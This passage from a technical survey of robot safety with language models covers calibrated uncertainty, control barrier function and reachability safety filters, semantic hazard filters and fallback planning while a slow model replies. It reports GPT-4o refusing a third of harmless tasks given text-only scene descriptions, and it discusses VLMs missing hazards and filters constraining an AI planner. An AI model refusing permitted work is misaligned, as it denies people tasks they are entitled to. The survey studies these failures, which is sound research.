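The counting argument fails if the new scenario comes from a different source than the calibration scenarios. Examples from an office kitchen are a poor guide to a home with different objects and habits. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples with the person who will use it. The argument also fails if the engineer replaces the language model, because the threshold came from the old model's probabilities. The engineer then has to score the examples again with the new model.

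Some versions of conformal prediction tolerate a limited difference between the two sources. Wang, Tong and colleagues mention them as a possible extension of HERACLEs but did not include them. These versions work only if the new scenarios stay within a stated distance of the old ones, and the engineer has to justify that distance.

A closed-loop robot can also reach situations during a task that the calibration didn't cover. In KnowNo's multi-step examples, every scene follows from correct earlier actions. If the gripper drops the sponge, the next picture shows it on the floor, a scene that none of those examples contains. The robot may still finish the task by replanning, but the 85% guarantee no longer covers the steps that follow. To cover them, an engineer could include dropped objects and other failures in the calibration tasks, as long as they occur about as often there as in real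 use.

### Missing options and mistaken answers

The threshold can keep the correct action only if the model suggested it. KnowNo's "option not listed here" covers gaps in the model's suggestions, but a person then has to supply the action. When S-ATLAS had GPT-3.5 suggest four joint actions, the list contained a valid one in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Raising the number of suggestions from four to ten made no difference for three robots.

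Errors in perception can remove the right option too. KnowNo's language model reads a written list of objects, and Ren and colleagues say a main limitation is that the method assumes this list is complete and correct. In the food-sorting test, the vision software often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the team kept them out of the same scene. If a VLM read the image itself, the guarantee could cover some of these errors, because the calibration scores would reflect them.

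People also have to answer correctly. If a person answered one question in ten wrongly and the kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of its tasks, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%. When several actions are acceptable, the multi-step proof also requires the person to pick the one the model rated highest. Someone who would accept either drink should therefore choose the Coke if the model rated it above the Sprite.

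### A dropped sponge and a burn

The permitted error rate weights all failures equally. Fetching the wrong sponge and handing a child a hot cup each count as one failure, and a target success rate of 85% does not specify how the remaining 15% divides between minor and dangerous failures.

An engineer could set a separate, much stricter target for dangerous actions, but that takes more data. The $k$th smallest score exists only if $k$ is no larger than $N$, which requires

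$$N \ge \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} .$$

A permitted error rate of 5% requires only 19 calibration examples, while a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999. With 999 examples, the threshold is the worst score among them, so a single example in which the model gave the correct option almost no probability would make the robot ask about nearly everything. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and four hours for 400 multi-step ones, so collecting 999 is feasible. An error rate of one in a million would require too many examples to collect, so a limit that the robot must never cross needs a component that checks the motion itself.

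## Safety filters between the planner and the motors

A safety filter receives each command just before the motors do, and changes or blocks any command that would take the robot out of a defined safe set. It checks the motion itself, whereas a checker that works only on named actions has no information about the arm's path and can approve "place the cup beside the laptop" even if the arm will carry the cup across the keyboard. The command can come from a VLM's plan, a trained network or a person with a joystick, because the filter needs only the command and the current state of the robot and its surroundings.

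### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

One way to build a filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), written $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set contains every state with

$$h(x) \ge 0 .$$

The filter permits a command only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Some systems replace $\alpha h$ with a curve that rises with $h$, which has the same effect.

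Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from an obstacle, and its motors carry out any speed command at once. If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, then $h = d - 0.2$. When the robot approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.2) .$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a robot 0.5 m away may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. At 0.3 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero.

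The robot can't cross the limit even if the planner demands full speed all the way. The fastest approach that the filter permits has $dh/dt = -\alpha h$, which gives

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} = 0.3\,e^{-t} .$$

The margin is 11 cm after one second and 1.5 cm after three, and it never reaches zero. Every other permitted motion keeps $h$ on or above this curve. The proof does not depend on the planner, so a bad plan cannot invalidate it. If something pushes the robot inside the limit, $h$ becomes negative and the same condition forces the robot to retreat. At 0.1 m from the obstacle, it would have to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster.

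In practice, a filter runs on a computer and holds each speed until its next update. If the updates are $\Delta t$ apart, the fastest permitted approach multiplies $h$ by $1 - \alpha\,\Delta t$ each time, so $h$ stays positive as long as $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is below 1. At 45 updates per second, $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is about 0.02. But with 1.5 seconds between updates, the robot would travel 0.45 m at the permitted 0.3 m/s and end up 5 cm from the obstacle. The filter therefore has to run in one of the fast layers, without waiting for a VLM.

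### The nearest permitted command

When a command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest one that satisfies it:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{planner}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_i}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h_i \;\text{ for every hazard } i .$$

At 0.5 m from the obstacle, the filter reduces a commanded approach speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s and leaves a command of 0.2 m/s unchanged. If the robot can also move sideways, the filter limits only its speed towards the obstacle. A command of 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.2 m/s sideways becomes 0.3 m/s towards it, with the sideways speed unchanged.

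This is a quadratic program, meaning the objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear in $u$. Each hazard adds one constraint, and a computer can typically solve such a problem within milliseconds.

### Keeping a cup of water away from a laptop

An ordinary collision filter allows a robot to carry a cup of water over a laptop, because the air above the laptop is empty. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that closes off such space when the held object makes it dangerous. It works in four steps:

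1. A depth camera records between 50 and 200 images of the scene. Software separates the objects, builds a cloud of 3D points for each one, and labels it from a standard list of categories.
2. GPT-4o receives the name of the held object, a short description of the scene and the label of one scene object at a time. It judges whether a relation such as "above" or "under" would be unsafe, whether the robot should be cautious near that object, and whether it may rotate what it is holding. The system repeats each question about a relation and takes the majority answer.
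3. If water above the laptop is unsafe, software extends the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the resulting column. The function $h$ is positive outside this surface and negative inside it.
4. During the task, a quadratic program runs 45 times a second. It finds the joint speeds closest to the command that satisfy the constraints on hazards, collisions and joint limits.

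An answer of "caution" reduces how fast the arm may approach the surface. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced the curve $h^2$ with $\tfrac14 h^2$, which cut the permitted rate to a quarter. A ban on rotation is weaker because it only adds a penalty to the cost function, so the filter discourages tilting the cup but doesn't rule it out. They chose a penalty because a strict limit could leave the optimization program without a solution.

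The team tested the filter on a Franka FR3 arm that a person steered by remote control. They recorded five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm violated at least one constraint.

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
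| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the quadratic program enforced its constraints on a real arm. The team counted violations against the list that GPT-4o had helped to produce, so the zeros are not evidence that the constraints were the right ones. If GPT-4o had overlooked the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

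Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o's list of constraints separately, on a set of more than 50 with known answers. When GPT-4o judged one item at a time, it found 99% of the correct constraints, versus 78% when it wrote the whole list at once. However, only 60% of the constraints it named were correct, so about four in ten closed off space unnecessarily. The team adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so performance in unfamiliar scenes could be worse.

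In a real kitchen, networks trained on demonstrations supplied the commands for five transport tasks. The filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people who moved a bottle by remote control completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it. They were in violation 0% of the time with the filter and 5% without it.

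Heating a metal cup in a microwave is unsafe whatever path the arm takes, so a filter that blocks the arm at the door leaves the robot holding a cup it can't deliver. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to decide first whether to refuse the task. If the VLM accepts the task, it names the hazardous pairs of objects, and software bends the arm's path around the resulting regions. The software uses a related obstacle-avoidance method rather than a CBF. On a real arm, this system moved a cup past a laptop safely in all five runs, while ordinary collision avoidance did so in one.

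### States from which failure is unavoidable

The robot in the speed example could change its speed instantly. A heavy robot needs room to brake, so it may be unable to avoid crossing the limit even while it is still outside it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the second way to build a filter, computes the states from which the robot cannot avoid crossing the limit.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the standard definition. Failure means reaching a state with $h(s) < 0$, and the value of a state is

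$$V(s) = \max_{\text{all ways of acting}} \; \min_{\text{all later times}} \; h .$$

This is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If $V(s)$ is negative, nothing the robot does can prevent failure. The value also satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\, h(s),\; \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr) \Bigr\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows command $a$. A computer can start with $V = h$ and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. With each pass, the unsafe set grows to include the states from which every command leads into it.

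Suppose the robot in the example can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². From speed $v$, it needs $v^2/(2 \times 0.5) = v^2$ metres to stop, so while it is approaching,

$$V = d - 0.2 - v^2 .$$

At a distance of 0.5 m, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s has a $V$ of 0.05 m and can stop in time. At 0.6 m/s, $V$ is −0.06 m, and the robot will overshoot even with full braking. A filter based on $V$ can leave the planner in control until $V$ is nearly zero and then apply the brakes.

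The calculation gives the exact boundary between avoidable and unavoidable failure, whereas a CBF works only if the engineer has found a suitable $h$. But the classical version needs known dynamics, a failure set written by hand and a state with few variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells if the state is distance and speed, but $10^{28}$ if it is the angles and speeds of seven joints.

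### Filters that take instructions in words

Safety rules can also come from the user while the robot is running. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a safety filter for mobile robots that accepts such rules. GPT-4o translates an instruction such as "move slowly on the carpet" into a template with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. In 60 attempts, it filled in the template correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight.

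Cameras then locate the object. The filter tries 50 command sequences in each of two rounds to estimate the best worst-case margin over a short horizon, which approximates $V$ without a grid. If the planner's command would leave too little margin, the filter uses the safest sequence it found. Feng and colleagues tested 22 instructions five times each in simulation.

| Type of instruction | Obeyed, collision filter only | Obeyed, language filter | Timed out, language filter |
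|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Do not pass beneath something | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| Keep a set distance | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Slow down near something | 17% | 93% | 3% |
| Two rules together | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Vague warnings ("be extra careful near stairs") | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The simulator supplied exact positions and noise-free images. In a cluttered real office, a small wheeled robot also followed an instruction not to go under a standing desk. The version with only a collision filter did not follow this instruction. The method does not formally guarantee continued safety, because the horizon is short and random sampling can miss the only sequence that would have worked.

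Tabbara and colleagues instead trained one network to estimate $V$ for many instructions. They took the image and text encoder from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot commands. The encoder compresses the camera images, the robot's own readings and a rule such as "avoid the milk box" into 2,048 numbers, called a latent space. A second network learns from simulated trials to estimate each command's value from those numbers. If the value is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the nearest one with a high enough value.

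The results were much weaker than those of filters with explicit geometry. When the robot had to move a block past obstacles, the filter cut collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but successful episodes fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at stacking three blocks in a prescribed order. The unfiltered controller always reached for a wrong block, but the filter steered it to the right ones in 80% of episodes.

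A further test used one forbidden and one permitted object per scene. With objects the filter had been trained on, the block-moving robot hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. With unseen objects, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished between the two objects. In the wiping task, collisions with the forbidden object rose from 38% to 56%. New block colours made no difference with three blocks, but with four, the share of episodes in the right order fell from 64% to 44%. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee the robot will obey the rule.

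A VLM can also have a smaller role, in which its mistakes do less damage. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) use a VLM only to adjust $\alpha$. The model scores how strongly the robot should yield to what the camera shows, and a higher score lowers $\alpha$ within limits set by distance and speed. In simulation, the robot kept 1.55 m from a person and 1.14 m from an object in the same place. The proof for a stationary obstacle holds for any positive $\alpha$, even one that changes over time, so a wrong score may bring the robot uncomfortably close to someone but cannot by itself take it past the safety limit. This protection is possible because geometric sensing detects the obstacles, so the VLM doesn't have to name them.

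### What the guarantee depends on

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, list the conditions under which a CBF filter's safety guarantee holds for an arm. The hazard must stay still, the state and shapes must be known exactly, and the arm must start in a safe state. The filter's optimization problem must also always have a solution, which the arm must carry out continuously and as the model predicts. They then test a filter that meets these conditions only approximately. It filters commands from $\pi_{0.5}$ to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm from one object.

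Over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, although the theorem guarantees zero. The test was strict, counting any disturbance of the hazard by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only direct contact between robot and hazard counts, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. In tests on a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

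A wrong model of the motion can defeat the filter by itself. If the robot in the first example has brakes that manage only 0.1 m/s², the filter still permits 0.3 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m. Stopping from that speed takes

$$\frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 0.1} = 0.45 \text{ m},$$

and the robot has only 0.3 m left before the limit. The fault is insufficient control authority, which means that the motors cannot produce the correction the filter relies on. Brunke and colleagues assume that the arm follows joint-speed commands directly. This is reasonable for a slow arm with good motor controllers, but less so for a heavy mobile robot.

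The calculation also changes when the obstacle moves. If the obstacle approaches at 0.4 m/s, the robot 0.5 m away has to retreat at 0.1 m/s to satisfy the condition. A filter that measures the distance continuously but leaves out the obstacle's speed would still permit the robot to approach at 0.3 m/s, and the robot could cross the limit in just over half a second. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the obstacle's position but does not include its speed.

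Updating obstacle positions helps a filter prevent collisions when the obstacles move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter that records the obstacle's position only at the start with one that tracks every object and identifies the robot's current target from the vision-language-action model's internal signals. With moving obstacles, the average collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with the fixed position and 27% with tracking. With stationary obstacles, the fixed version did slightly better (21% against 27%) because it used exact data from the simulator. Both filters guarded only the hand, and the robot's elbow and upper arm occasionally hit obstacles.

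Better perception would not remove all the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 30 cm, Agarwal and Raghunathan measured collisions in 30.3% of episodes if the filter kept using the hazard's initial position, 22.4% if it tracked the hazard, and 18.4% if it received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. The collisions in that last case must have other causes, such as the unguarded upper arm or the filter's approximation of how the joints move.

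The quadratic program may also have no solution. With stationary hazards and direct control of speed, standing still always satisfies the CBF condition, because $dh/dt$ is then zero. If hazards move, standing still may violate the condition. When the program has no solution, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the planner's original command, while Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Some filters avoid having to choose between these responses by always keeping a safe fallback trajectory available.

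The list of hazards is the hardest assumption to check, because no theorem covers it. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues measured how often seven VLMs missed a hazard in their tabletop scenes, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a set of predefined functions, such as "avoid above", that the model had to choose from. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Hazards missed, ordinary prompt | Hazards missed, predefined functions |
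|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |

None of the seven models found every hazard. The predefined functions improved a combined accuracy score for five models, but four missed more hazards with them. For a filter, missing a hazard is worse than flagging an unnecessary one, because the filter adds no constraint for a missed hazard. The scenes were few and simple, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a crowded kitchen.

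A wrong name has much the same effect as a missing one. In 6 of 624 episodes of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tracking test, the VLM gave a plausible but incorrect description of the hazard, and the filter protected a different object. These errors did not show up in the average collision rate.

A second VLM watching the robot would be a poor safeguard against such gaps. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven VLMs 500 images, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations, and several others labelled nearly every image as safe.

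### When the filter blocks the robot

The quadratic program finds the nearest permitted command, which may be to stand still. Suppose the robot holds a cup to the left of a laptop and has to place it on the right. The planner's command points straight across. As the cup nears the forbidden column, the filter reduces the speed towards zero, and since the command has no sideways part, the arm never goes around. Someone with a joystick would notice the arm slowing and steer past the laptop, but a VLM that has already written its plan won't know the arm has slowed unless the software reports it.

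Robots do get stuck this way. In Feng and colleagues' simulated trials, about 14 of 110 ended in a timeout. In half of these, the vision software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the route planner even though a safe route existed and both had the same map of forbidden areas.

In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, episodes in which the robot touched nothing but failed to finish rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. Overall completion was about the same in both cases (60.0% and 61.6%), so many of these episodes would probably have failed without the filter too, and with a collision. With the filter, they ended without a collision, and a new plan might have completed some of them.

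Unnecessary constraints make blocking more likely. When Sosa Guzmán and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written description of the scene instead of an image, it refused 30 of 90 harmless tasks and 24 of 93 that needed only a careful route. With the image, it refused none of these. With either input, it correctly refused all 96 tasks that no route could make safe.

When a filter blocks a command, the software should therefore report it to the planner as a failed action, together with the cause. The tabletop comparison by Wang and colleagues is indirect evidence for this, because replanning after failures corrected many of the reported placement errors but not the unreported ordering mistakes. If a filter changes a command without reporting it, the next image shows a cup still in the gripper, and the model has to infer the cause.

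A useful report would name the action, the hazard and the forbidden relation, such as "Placing the cup to the right of the laptop failed because water may not pass above the laptop." The VLM could then choose a spot on the near side, have the robot move the laptop first, or ask the user. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, the VLA model receives none of the filter's corrections while the robot carries out a batch of ten commands. They propose feeding the corrections back to the model but did not test the idea.

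When the filter blocks an action, the planner should be able to respond but not to remove the constraint that caused the block. Otherwise, a VLM that misclassifies the laptop as waterproof could remove the constraint that guards against that error. A person can remove a constraint that is wrong, such as a ban on carrying a dry sponge over a book.

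## Keeping a safe fallback while a slow model thinks

When a safety filter blocks an action, the VLM needs time to write a new plan, and the robot has to do something while it waits. VLCP's queries to GPT-5.5 took a median of 18.8 seconds. A robot that kept moving at 0.5 m/s for that long would travel

$$0.5 \text{ m/s} \times 18.8 \text{ s} = 9.4 \text{ m}$$

before the reply arrived, and half of the queries took longer. An arm at a table can usually hold still. A delivery drone has to stay in the air, and by the time the model recommends a landing site, the drone may have flown past it.

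*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) treats the language model's delay as part of the control problem. In its system, AESOP, a fast detector flags unusual scenes and a slower language model decides whether the robot should fall back. While the language model runs, a model predictive controller keeps the fallback manoeuvres reachable.

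### A fast detector and a slower language model

In the team's hardware experiment, a small drone had to land on a red box. If something prevented this, it could land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone.

The detector compares each new scene with scenes from ordinary flights. OWL-ViT, an object detector, turns the camera image into a list such as "drill on the ground". An embedding model then turns this text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $e$ is the vector for the new scene and $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

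$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert} .$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a score near −1 means the drone has encountered a very similar scene before. In most tests, the team set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes scored below it when each was compared with the others.

Unusual scenes can be harmless, so an alarm only starts the second stage. A language model receives the list of objects and the available fallbacks, then outputs either "continue" or one of the fallbacks. It should output "continue" for a keyboard on the floor and a fallback for another drone on the red box.

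A detector built on MPNet, a small embedding model, correctly classified 93% of written air-taxi scenarios. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning classified 86% correctly, but the detector had stored examples of nearly every ordinary object in the test. In simulated driving, which was harder, the MPNet version flagged 69% of the anomalies, and a version using Mistral, a model about 64 times larger, flagged 95%. Both raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes. These driving figures assume a correct list of the objects in each scene. When the vision model OWL-ViT supplied the list, the Mistral version's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

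Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a nuisance at ten checks per second. If successive images were independent, it would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, successive images look alike, so the alarms would come in clusters.

The language model also makes mistakes. On the air-taxi anomalies, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the real drone used, the figures were 82% and 28%.

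### Fallback plans that share their first seconds

Each fallback ends in a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can stay indefinitely without breaking a constraint. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) introduced such regions for robots whose vision system may fail completely. A drone standing on the ground with its motors off, for example, can't hit anything in mid-air, even if its obstacle detector has stopped working. The paper's controller adjusts normal flight so that a recovery region is always within reach.

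AESOP's controller plans several trajectories at every time step. Trajectory 0 pursues the task, and trajectories 1 to $d$ each lead to a different recovery region. They all obey the usual MPC constraints on states and commands, along with three more conditions:

$$x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}_R^i, \qquad u^i_0 = u^0_0, \qquad u^1_k = u^2_k = \dots = u^d_k \;\text{ for } k < K .$$

Here $T$ is the planning horizon, $\mathcal{X}_R^i$ is recovery region $i$, and $K$ is the maximum number of time steps the language model may take to reply. The first condition requires every fallback to end in its recovery region. The second requires the normal plan and the fallbacks to share the same next command, so the robot can still switch to a fallback after executing it. The third requires all the fallbacks to be identical for the first $K$ steps, so the robot can start falling back before it knows which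 one the language model will choose.

Suppose a warehouse robot can't reverse, and its two fallbacks are side aisles, the nearer one 2 m ahead. To keep both available, it must not pass the nearer turn-off before the model's reply arrives, so its average speed while waiting can be at most 2 m divided by the time limit for the reply. That is 1.33 m/s for a limit of 1.5 seconds, 0.47 m/s for 4.3 seconds, and 0.11 m/s for 18.8 seconds. AESOP's drone similarly slowed down after an alarm, and sped up again if the language model classified the anomaly as harmless.

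### Why the controller never runs out of fallbacks

The language model's choice would be worthless if the controller could lose every fallback halfway through a flight. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by proving recursive feasibility: if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later planning step. During normal flight, the proof builds the next plan from the current one:

1. The solver has found commands $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_T$ that bring the drone into a recovery region without breaking a constraint.
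2. The drone executes $u_0$ and arrives in the state that the controller predicted.
3. From there, the remaining commands $u_1, \dots, u_T$ still lead into the recovery region, but this plan is one command too short.
4. Because the drone can stay in the region indefinitely, some permitted command $v$ keeps it there. For a drone that has landed, $v$ is "leave the motors off". Adding $v$ completes the new plan:

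$$(u_0, u_1, \dots, u_T) \;\longrightarrow\; (u_1, \dots, u_T, v).$$

All the states in the new plan were already checked as part of the old one, except the last, which lies in the recovery region. The solver may find a better plan, but it can always return this one. The same argument applies at every later step.

The shift also explains why the theorem guarantees only one available fallback during normal flight. Two fallbacks that shared their first $K$ commands share only $K-1$ once the drone has executed the first one, but they need to share $K$. A single fallback doesn't have to share commands with any other, so one is always available. In practice, several usually remained available.

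When $k$ steps have passed since an alarm, the controller plans with a time limit of $K-k$ and a horizon of $T-k$, so the rest of the old plan is always a valid plan without any added steps. When the model returns a fallback, the drone follows the plan's branch for it and reaches the recovery region within $T+1$ steps of the alarm.

Step 2 assumes an exact model of the drone's motion, but the model used for the real drone left out the cushion of air that builds up under a drone close to a surface. This cushion pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the blue box. Together with a gap in the position tracking, this made the drone jump slightly before landing.

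### Simulated and real flights

The team simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model replied within 1.5 seconds. They counted how often the drone reached the landing region the model chose.

| Controller | What it does while waiting | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | Flies on and plans a recovery only after the reply | 15% |
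| Fallback-Safe MPC | Flies on, keeping some fallback reachable | 23% |
| AESOP | Follows the shared part of the fallback plans | 100% |

The 23% result shows that having a reachable fallback is not enough if the set of reachable fallbacks changes before the reply arrives. However, the comparison puts Fallback-Safe MPC at a disadvantage, because the original version starts the fallback at the alarm without waiting for a language model. AESOP's 100% is consistent with the theorem, but it measures whether the drone could carry out the model's choice, so a badly chosen region would still have counted as a success.

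On the real drone, the fast parts together took less than a tenth of a second on an onboard computer:

| Component | Mean time |
|---|---|
| OWL-ViT object detector | 0.025 s |
| MPNet embedding | 0.028 s |
| MPC solution | 0.023 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 18.88 s |

When another drone was on the red box, the drone pulled back and landed on the blue one. If both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. When a keyboard on the floor set off the detector, the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned. These were demonstrations, with no success rates reported.

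### When the reply is late

The theorem assumes that the reply always arrives within $K$. To choose $K$ for the real drone, the team queried GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 times and took the time within which 95% of the replies arrived, 4.3 seconds. About 25 of the 500 replies therefore took longer. No reply was late during the flights, but if one query in twenty exceeds the limit, the chance of at least one late reply in ten independent alarms is about 40%.

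Once the time limit passes, the robot has reached the end of the shared part of the plans. One fallback may require a left turn and another a right turn, and the controller has no rule for choosing between them. Sinha and colleagues leave the question of how to handle a timeout to future work.

A simple remedy would be to start a default fallback automatically when time runs out. Every branch obeys the constraints and ends in a recovery region, so this part of the guarantee would hold whichever branch the engineer chose. But the holding zone would be a better default than the blue box, because the constraints do not account for whether another drone is already on the box. The software would also have to ignore any reply that arrived after the default had started, or check that the drone could still reach the region named in the reply.

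A longer time limit makes late replies rarer but slows the robot, as in the warehouse example. The limit must also fit within the planning horizon, which was 10 seconds on the real drone. GPT-4's average reply would have taken nearly twice that. Newer models are not necessarily faster, since GPT-5.5 took about as long as GPT-4 in VLCP, although it was writing code there.

### Preparing the answers before the alarm

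*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the wait by doing the slow reasoning during normal operation. FORTRESS also removes the need to define landing regions by hand.

During normal flight, the VLM Molmo receives a camera image and a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". It returns points in the image, which software converts into 3D positions and stores. Another model lists general dangers for the setting, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". FORTRESS measures how close the descriptions of known safe scenes are to each danger in the embedding space. It sets a threshold for each danger so that only a small share of the safe descriptions are closer to the danger than the threshold.

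When an alarm is triggered, FORTRESS compares the objects around each possible position with these thresholds. Near a construction site, for example, a ladder alone is acceptable, but a person on a ladder is too close to "Worker Injury". A motion planner then searches for a path to a stored goal that avoids the flagged areas. If it finds none, it tries another goal.

| Task on the drone | When | Mean time |
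|---|---|---|
| Find landing points with Molmo | Before an alarm | 5.82 s |
| List dangers, depending on the model | Before an alarm | 3.68–15.65 s |
| Set the thresholds, depending on the embedding model | Before an alarm | 3.91–5.43 s |
| Check for danger | After an alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After an alarm | 1.28 s |

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover about 0.65 m in the 1.29 seconds after the alarm. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the remaining cases, every roof had something unsafe on it.

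The stored thresholds were also more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of unsafe and safe descriptions that a method labels correctly. The best embedding model scored 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for cars and 0.90 for a walking robot on a construction site. The best of three prompted models scored 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87 in the same settings. However, a different embedding model scored highest in each setting. Qwen2, the best on the construction site, scored only 0.72 for boats, so an engineer would have to test several models for each new setting.

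FORTRESS starts looking for a path only after the alarm, and nothing in normal flight ensures that one will exist. AESOP does ensure this, but it needs recovery regions in advance. The two methods could be combined, with a VLM proposing landing sites during flight and the controller keeping at least one reachable.

### The language model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control loops, describe such systems with one general model. A fast controller $\kappa$ computes each command from the current state $x$ and a set of parameters $\theta$, such as a target speed, a limit or the choice of a mode. The language model supplies new parameters at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and the controller uses each set until the next one arrives:

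$$u(t) = \kappa\bigl(x(t);\, \theta(t_k)\bigr) \quad \text{for } t_k \le t < t_{k+1} .$$

This resembles control over an unreliable network, which engineers have studied for decades:

| Language model | Network equivalent | Effect on the fast controller |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay | The instruction reflects an old scene |
| Failed call or timeout | Dropped packet | The last instruction stays in force |
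| Output made of text fragments | Rounded signal | The instruction can take only certain values |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | The command is off by a limited amount |

Control theory's results about delay apply well to slow models. Suppose a controller corrects an error at a rate $k$ times the error's size but uses a measurement that is $\tau$ seconds old. The error dies out only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. Otherwise, the late corrections overshoot and the system oscillates. With $\tau = 18.8$ seconds, $k$ must stay below 0.084 per second, so the controller may correct only about 8% of the error per second, which is too slow to balance a drone, though a language model with that delay can still set goals.

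Treating the model's delay like a dropped packet, and so keeping the last instruction, is riskier. This is harmless if the instruction was "hover", but dangerous if it was "land on the red box" and another drone has just landed there. AESOP's controller therefore changes course as soon as the alarm comes, without waiting for a new instruction.

VLCP does not fit this framework, because GPT-5.5 rewrites the fast controller itself. Du and Chan find that guarantees generally get weaker as the language model controls the motors more directly. They are strongest when engineers verify a model's program before use, and weakest when the model issues commands itself.

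### From a wrong answer to a bounded error

To treat a wrong answer as a disturbance, Du and Chan split the model's output into an ideal value and an error:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta .$$

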